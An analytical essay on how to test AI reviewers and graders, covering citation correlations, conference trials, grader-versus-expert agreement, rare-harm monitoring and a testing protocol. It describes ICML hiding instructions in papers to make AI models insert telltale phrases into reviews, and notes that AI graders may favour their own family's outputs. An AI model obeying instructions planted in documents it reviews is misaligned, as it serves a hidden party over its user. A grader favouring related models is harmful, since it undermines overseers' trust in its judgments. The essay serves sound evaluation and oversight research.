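Later citations reflect the views of many more researchers than review scores do, and they can capture originality, which planted errors can't test. But human scores predict citations poorly. Cortes and Lawrence found no link between the two among the papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, though they did find one among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that human scores predicted citations barely better than guessing the same number for every paper.

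These results sound worse for reviewers than they are. A conference has already used the scores to choose its papers, so accepted papers have similar scores, which weakens any correlation. Area chairs also use other information, so a paper accepted despite a low score usually had something else in its favour, which may later earn it citations.

Suppose scores correlate at 0.30 with citations across all submissions and the conference accepts 25% of them. In the last two rows of this table, the chairs give equal weight to the score and to information unrelated to it.

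| Basis of the decision | Correlation among accepted papers | Correlation among rejected papers |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Score and other information that has a correlation of 0.30 with citations | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Score and other information that has a correlation of 0.50 with citations | 0.00 | 0.14 |

The last row has the same pattern that Cortes and Lawrence found, even though the scores are equally informative in every row. Selection may therefore explain their result, but reviewers may also be unable to tell which good papers will become influential. So a tester can't conclude from accepted papers alone that scores are useless. Adding the rejected papers doesn't solve the problem, because acceptance itself brings a paper readers, so scores partly cause the citations they seem to predict. Authors also often improve a rejected paper before publishing it elsewhere.

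The comparison with a constant guess can also understate how useful the scores are. A correlation of 0.30 reduces the squared error of a prediction by only 9% (0.30²), so scores could help considerably in ranking papers and still barely beat the constant.

Citations are also biased toward prestige. Researchers who cite a paper can see who wrote it, as reviewers can in single-blind review. Famous authors have more readers and larger networks, so their papers would probably be cited more even if the work were no better. An AI evaluator that favours famous names would then predict citations more accurately than a fair one, just as it would agree more with biased reviewers. Papers in large or fashionable fields have a similar citation advantage.

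A tester who checks an evaluator against citation counts should first predict each paper's count from its field, its publication date and its authors' earlier citation counts, then measure how much the evaluator's score improves that prediction. The evaluator should read the papers with the authors' names removed, and the tester should compare papers of the same age.

Papers old enough to have a meaningful citation count may also be in the model's training data, along with signs of how influential they became. The safe method is to record the evaluator's scores for new papers now and compare them with citation counts in a few years, but the developer will probably have replaced the model by then.

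## Setting the pass mark for a particular use

An error rate that is acceptable in one job can be dangerous in another, because the harm a mistake does depends on whether anyone can catch it. An author can ignore a bad comment on a draft, but if a model wrongly rejects the paper, the author can only submit it elsewhere. A tester should therefore work out how much harm each kind of error would do in the evaluator's role before choosing the tests.

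### What errors cost in each role

Suppose a criticism has a probability *p* of being right. Raising it is worthwhile if

*p* × cost of missing a real flaw > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

which means that *p* must exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs. If a false alarm wastes 10 minutes of an author's time and a missed flaw costs ten hours, any criticism with more than a 1.6% chance of being right is worth raising (10/610). If a criticism leads straight to rejection and a wrong rejection costs as much as a wrong acceptance, the threshold is 50%. The first figure is too low in practice, since an author who gets sixty bad comments for every good one will stop reading them.

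| Role | Most costly errors | Tests that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser to authors | Missed flaws, long lists of false alarms | Planted errors, false alarms per paper |
| Assistant to a reviewer | Wrong points that the reviewer adopts | Fact-checks, a randomised trial against unassisted reviewers |
| Extra reviewer | Mistakes the other reviewers also make, favouritism | Held-out reviewer, shared errors, prestige bias |
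| Sole decider | Wrong rejections, any consistent bias | All of the above, with a panel as the standard, plus repeat runs and accept share |
| Overseer of AI systems | Missed harmful outputs, too many false alarms to check | Sensitivity and specificity at the real rate of harm, favouritism towards related models |

### Advising authors

Google offered authors AI feedback on their drafts before the ICML 2026 deadline, and only the authors saw the feedback. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that the tool commented on about 4,500 papers, usually within half an hour. Of the 869 authors who answered a survey, 92.1% would use it again. Among those whose papers included theory, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experimental results ran new experiments because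 of the feedback.

These are good results for an adviser, though Google built the tool and helped write the report. Authors who found the feedback useless may also have skipped the survey, and the published results don't include a count of false alarms. A planted-error test would provide one. Agreement with human scores hardly matters in this role, because nobody accepts or rejects a paper based on the feedback.

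### Helping reviewers

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of an AI system that commented on reviews rather than papers at ICLR 2025. The system pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks, and reviewers could ignore its comments. The researchers split the papers into three equal groups. They selected none of the reviews for feedback in the first group, half of each paper's reviews in the second and all of them in the third. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group.

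Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of those in the control group. The first figure excludes 3,521 reviews that were selected for feedback but got none, mostly because they were already well written, so the comparison slightly overstates the system's effect. Reviewers updated at least 22.4% of all selected reviews after feedback, still more than double the control figure. Two researchers compared 100 updated reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the updated version 89% of the time. That sample contained only reviews whose authors had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions.

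The effect on decisions is less clear. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. With groups of roughly 7,700 and 3,850 papers, the 95% interval for the difference is about −0.3 to +3.3 percentage points, so the trial can't rule out an effect of three points.

The system could also give no feedback, an option that a decider lacks. Thakkar and colleagues ran all feedback through automatic checks and withheld it for 829 reviews because it failed the checks twice. The system could tell reviewers that they had misread the paper only if it quoted the passage that showed this. An assistant that gives no feedback when the evidence is weak can pass with a lower detection rate, as long as its comments are nearly always right.

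ICML 2026 tested a looser kind of help, in which reviewers chose their own AI tools. One policy banned AI, while the other let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. Kim and colleagues took the 16,877 papers whose authors had agreed to the permissive policy and randomly moved 10% to the ban. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, with average scores of 3.31 and 3.32 respectively. The researchers also randomly assigned some willing reviewers to a policy, and 940 papers received reviews under both. Average scores for the same paper differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.067 to 0.071.

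This near-zero estimate measures the effect of the policy, which many reviewers did not follow. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used AI, compared with 91.5% under the permissive policy. An AI-text detector found a much smaller difference, classifying 48.2% of reviews by the randomly assigned reviewers as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy.

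The size of this contrast determines how much we can learn from the trial about AI use itself. If the policy changed whether 69% of reviewers used AI, as the survey suggests, the interval rules out an average effect of AI use on scores of more than about 0.1 points (0.071/0.69). If it changed the behaviour of only 13%, as the detector suggests, an effect of about 0.55 points is still possible. The detector misses uses that leave no trace in the text, such as asking a model to explain a proof, so the true contrast is probably larger than 13%. But the survey is also flawed, because only 1,486 of nearly 20,000 eligible people answered and ICML left out those it had caught breaking the rules.

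The average score can also stay the same while individual papers' scores change, if AI help raises some and lowers others. The permissive policy did not allow AI to judge papers, although 36.5% of the surveyed reviewers under it admitted at least one forbidden use. The trial is good evidence that a conference can permit limited AI help without changing its average scores, but it provides little evidence about letting a model judge papers.

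The NeurIPS 2026 experiment should isolate the effect of AI help better, because its reviewers use a model built into the reviewing site, which logs every exchange. Area chairs blindly assess reviews from three randomly assigned conditions: no model, free use of the model, and use with structured guidance. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. They will cover only reviewers and authors who consented, and area chairs' opinions of the reviews will not establish whether the reviews are right. The organisers could check this by planting errors in a few papers. They could also test whether two assisted reviewers agree with each other more than with unassisted ones, which would suggest that the model is replacing their judgment.

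### Adding a reviewer

The AAAI-26 pilot is the largest test of an AI as an extra reviewer. Each paper received an AI review in addition to at least two human ones. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, the system wrote all 22,977 reviews in less than a day for under a dollar each. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and they did not replace any human reviewers.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each rating one review on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews scored better on six of nine criteria, with the largest leads in spotting technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). They scored worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Among committee members, 46.6% said the AI review had found something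 a human would have had trouble catching, and 49.4% said it had missed something a human would probably have caught.

The respondents chose to take part and knew which reviews were AI-written. The mix of judges also differed, with authors returning 65% of the questionnaires about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors are harsher critics of the reviews they receive, the pooled comparison favours the AI. This may have inflated the gap, but it can't explain the whole result, because authors preferred the AI reviews even more strongly than committee members did.

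Only 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, but each paper had two human reviewers. If every reviewer were equally likely to change their mind, at least one would do so for about a quarter of papers (1 − 0.862²). It is unknown whether these changes improved the evaluations, because every paper had an AI review and there was no control group. A future pilot could withhold the AI review from a random tenth of papers to provide one.

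In the pilot's planted-error test, which had no human baseline, the system found 64% of the errors in 783 altered papers, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It was weakest on errors affecting a paper's significance, finding 45% of them, compared with 76% of errors affecting correctness. One of its internal stages had caught 53% of the significance errors, so some were lost when the system assembled the final review.

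An AI used as an extra reviewer needs to match a held-out human and also make the panel's average score more reliable. The tester can check for this improvement by measuring whether the average agrees better with that of a second, independent panel when the AI's score is included. If agreement doesn't improve, the AI's score should not count.

### Deciding alone

A model that decides by itself must at least accept a sensible number of papers. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test of six OpenAI models on 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four accepted nearly every paper and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds, while the conference had accepted less than 25% of its submissions. The comparison is fair only if the 137 papers were typical submissions. All six models are also old now, and newer models can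 accept too few papers, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it accepted 10% of those in Guo's test.

A conference can fix the accept share by ranking papers and taking the top quarter, but the ranking has to be as good as a committee's. Testing this requires comparing the model with a second panel on the same papers, using a strict non-inferiority margin and reporting results separately for each field. The prestige test needs its own margin because an evaluator could match a committee's overall accuracy while making more of its mistakes on papers by unknown authors.

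Narrowing the role makes the standard easier to meet. A model might decide only the papers it places far from the threshold and leave the rest to a committee. The tester would then measure errors only on the papers the model decides, and would need to check a random sample of them by hand because otherwise no one would see the model's confident mistakes.

### Grading AI systems

Developers use AI graders, and conferences want AI reviewers, because expert judgment is slow and expensive. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on tasks from real occupations, found that an expert needed 109 minutes on average to assess one piece of work. Its experts compared a model's work with a professional's and chose the better one or called a tie. The researchers scored each pair of judgments 1 if they matched, 0 if they were opposite and 0.5 if only one was a tie. Pairs of experts averaged 70.8%, and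 an automated grader built on GPT-5 averaged 65.7% with the experts.

A program that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, so it is fairer to compare the grader and the experts by how far they exceed that level. The experts exceeded it by 20.8 points and the grader by 15.7, or about three quarters as much. Dividing the raw agreement figures gives 93%, but this credits the grader for agreement that the tie-only program would also achieve. The grader also agreed less with experts about work by capable OpenAI models, possibly because models tend to favour their own output. A developer most needs reliable grading for its best models, so the tester should report agreement separately for each company's models. *GDPval* does not treat the grader as a full substitute for experts, and it excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not handle them reliably.

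*MKA* (2026) reused this measure for professional tasks with objective pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether a computed value is correct. The grader agreed with people 96.2% of the time, which the paper describes as 96.4% of the human level of 99.8%. But the grader disagreed with people on 3.8% of judgments, 19 times the 0.2% rate at which people disagreed with one another. When human agreement is nearly perfect, a pass mark set a few percentage points below it is far too lenient.

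Medical graders usually check an answer against a list of criteria written by doctors. Their results are often reported as macro-F1. F1 combines the share of a grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of met criteria that the grader marks as met. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for "not met", so both verdicts count equally. A perfect score is 1. HealthBench, an OpenAI test of health conversations, made this approach popular. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) rechecked HealthBench's GPT-4.1 grader against 6,200 physician grades and got 0.707, almost the same as the published 0.709.

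Whether 0.707 is good depends on how well physicians agree with each other. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese successor to HealthBench, had two groups of physicians judge the same 82,500 criteria. The macro-F1 between the two groups averaged 0.772 across the eleven models tested, and a GPT-5.1 grader's macro-F1 with the groups averaged 0.759. A small model trained on physicians' labels reached 0.826. That higher score doesn't make it a better judge than a physician, because a model that has learned the majority view also repeats the majority's mistakes.

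*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its grader scored 0.930 against the majority vote of three physicians. Each physician scored 0.904 on average against the other two, with a fourth settling disagreements. Both references are effectively a majority of three people, so this is a fair held-out comparison, and the grader passes it. On dangerous errors, however, the grader scored 0.906 and the physicians 0.930. The grader's interval (0.825 to 0.970) is too wide to show either that it is worse than the physicians or that it is good enough at the most important part of the job. An overseer should therefore have a separate pass mark for dangerous errors.

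| Benchmark | Measure | AI grader with humans | Humans with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | Agreement, counting ties as half | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| *MKA* | Same verdict on a criterion | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| *ClinConsensus*, GPT-5.1 | Macro-F1 | 0.759 | 0.772 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Macro-F1 | 0.930 | 0.904 |

Experts disagree far more on some tasks than on others, so a fixed cutoff doesn't make sense here, just as it doesn't in peer review. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports that ten physicians who marked AI answers agreed 84.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.612. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), two human graders' scores were within ten percentage points of each other in only 46.7% of cases, and the AI's and a human's scores were that close in 40%.

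In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of German tax law, three human graders marked 20 statements with an intraclass correlation of just 0.367. By the Spearman–Brown formula, their average would have a reliability of 0.63 and a noise ceiling of about 0.80. The AI grader's rank correlation with the average human score was a Kendall's tau of 0.718, which corresponds to an ordinary correlation of roughly 0.90 if the scores are bell-shaped. No evaluator should beat the ceiling by that much, so the result can't be taken at face value. The likeliest explanations are that 20 statements are too few to estimate human reliability, and that differences in the graders' harshness lowered the 0.367 but barely affected the ranking.

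### When harmful outputs are rare

Most of these benchmarks contain a fair mix of good and bad answers, but an overseer in real use may have to find a few harmful outputs among thousands of safe ones. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, 1% of them harmful, and the overseer has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Harmful | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
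| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, or 15%, are right. The overseer is correct on 95% of outputs, while a program that flags nothing is correct on 99%. For half the flags to be right, specificity would have to rise to 99.1%.

A low share of correct flags is acceptable if a person checks each flag, since reviewing 585 outputs is much less work than reviewing 10,000, but not if each flag triggers a penalty. The ten missed outputs are harder to deal with, because a random sample of 500 unflagged outputs would contain none of them 59% of the time. Finding no harmful outputs in such a sample is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator caught them all, so testers have to measure sensitivity on known harmful cases instead.

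ICML's enforcement of its AI ban shows how a test should change when false alarms do serious harm. The conference hid instructions in each paper that would make a model insert two unusual phrases into its review. It estimated the chance of even one false match among about 53,000 reviews at 1 in 10,000. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% could have wrongly flagged about 50 reviews. The phrases turned up in only 1.5% of reviews, so the method surely missed most of the banned use. But a match could get a reviewer's own submission rejected, as happened with 497 papers, so ICML was right to put specificity far ahead of sensitivity.

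The same 0.1% false-alarm rate matters much less when the thing being detected is common. NeurIPS ran an AI-text detector on 969 position papers, and it gave 273 of them its highest score. At that rate, about one of the 273 would be a mistake, if a rate measured on other texts holds for these papers.

### How noisy labels spoil the correction

The overseer in the example flags 5.85% of outputs although only 1% are harmful. If its sensitivity and specificity are known, the tester can recover the true rate:

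true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085/0.85 = 1%.

The result is very sensitive to the specificity. If the specificity is 96% instead of 95%, the estimated rate of harm more than doubles to 2.2%, and at 94% the estimate falls slightly below zero, which is impossible for a rate. To estimate the rate of harm to within half a percentage point, the tester would need about 10,000 outputs known to be safe just to measure the specificity precisely enough.

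The people who label the test outputs also make mistakes. Suppose they miss 20% of harmful outputs and wrongly call 2% of safe ones harmful, independently of the overseer. They would label 278 of the 10,000 outputs harmful, and only 80 of those labels would be right. Measured against these labels, the overseer's sensitivity appears to be 29% and its specificity 94.8%. Putting the unrounded figures into the formula gives an estimated true rate of 2.78%, almost three times the actual rate. This is exactly the share of outputs that the labellers called harmful, because with a representative test sample the correction can only recover the rate at which labellers would call outputs harmful.

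*ClinConsensus* shows how much the choice of labellers can matter. The GPT-5.1 grader scored the answers as meeting 36.9% of the criteria, while the two physician groups scored them as meeting 51.0% and 54.3%. Correcting the grader would therefore give either 51.0% or 54.3%, depending on which group's labels were used. The 3.3-point gap is small when about half the criteria are met, but it is more than three times the rate of harm in the example.

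Testers often add extra harmful cases to a test set because a representative sample has so few. This makes the problem worse when the labels are noisy. If half the test outputs are harmful and the labellers make the same mistakes as before, 100 of every 500 harmful outputs are labelled safe. The overseer correctly flags most of these, so its measured specificity is only 81%. The corrected rate of harm is then about −20%. An enriched test set is useful only if its labels are nearly perfect, so the tester should build it from planted cases or have several experts settle every disputed label.

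### Whether "no worse than humans" is enough

People who would accept an AI decider that is no worse than human reviewers can point to the flaws in the present system. King and Worthington list reviewers with weak incentives and too little expertise, long delays, and major errors that nobody catches. Turner, who thinks publication decisions still need an accountable editor, had a paper about AI in peer review in review for over six months, partly because a reviewer stopped responding. If a model can do the job equally well in a day, insisting that it do better keeps authors waiting for no gain in accuracy. A single model is also easier to inspect. A tester can run it on thousands of papers, find a bias and try to correct it before the model is used, which no conference could do with 17,000 reviewers.

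The case against is that a model with the same error rate as human reviewers can still shut out more good papers, because it can repeat its mistakes. Suppose reviewers at each of three conferences wrongly reject a good paper 30% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all three reject it is 2.7% (0.3³). If all three conferences use one model that has the same error rate but always repeats its verdict, the chance is 30%, about eleven times as high. Some respondents to the ICML survey also worried about losing the different backgrounds that human reviewers bring to a paper, and others feared that authors would start writing for the model.

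By the same arithmetic, a consistent model does better than human reviewers on bad papers. If each conference wrongly accepts a bad paper 10% of the time, three independent attempts get it published 27% of the time, while a consistent model accepts it only 10% of the time. Human reviewers share some errors, so the real difference is smaller for both good and bad papers.

Even so, matching humans on each decision seems too low a standard for a model that judges everything, especially in fields where a rejected idea may be the important one. An appeal process would help, but in this example it would have to reverse 91% of the model's wrong rejections to do as well as three independent conferences. "No worse than humans" is a reasonable standard when a person still makes the decision, or when other conferences use different reviewers. When the model is the only judge, the tester should compare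 whole systems, including what happens to a paper after several attempts. The same applies to a model that oversees AI systems, because any kind of harm it can't recognise will get past it every time.

### A protocol for testing

1. State the role and what each error would cost. Fix the measures, the margins and the number of items before anyone sees a result.
2. Record the exact model version, prompt, software and settings. The pass applies only to that combination.
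3. Collect fresh human judgments of the same items, from at least three people per item who work independently and without AI, and check that they kept to this.
4. Require a pass on each test that matters for the role. A good average must not make up for a failure on dangerous errors or on papers by unknown authors.
5. Retest at every update. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two successive generations of one model family graded how serious 171 omissions from clinical notes were. They agreed 66% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.177. Graders from two different families reached 0.662 when they followed a written rubric, so fix the rubric along with the model.
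6. Let anyone affected appeal to a person who judges the case before seeing the AI's verdict. Have people check a random sample of the other decisions too, because nobody appeals against a wrongful acceptance or a harmful output that the overseer passed.
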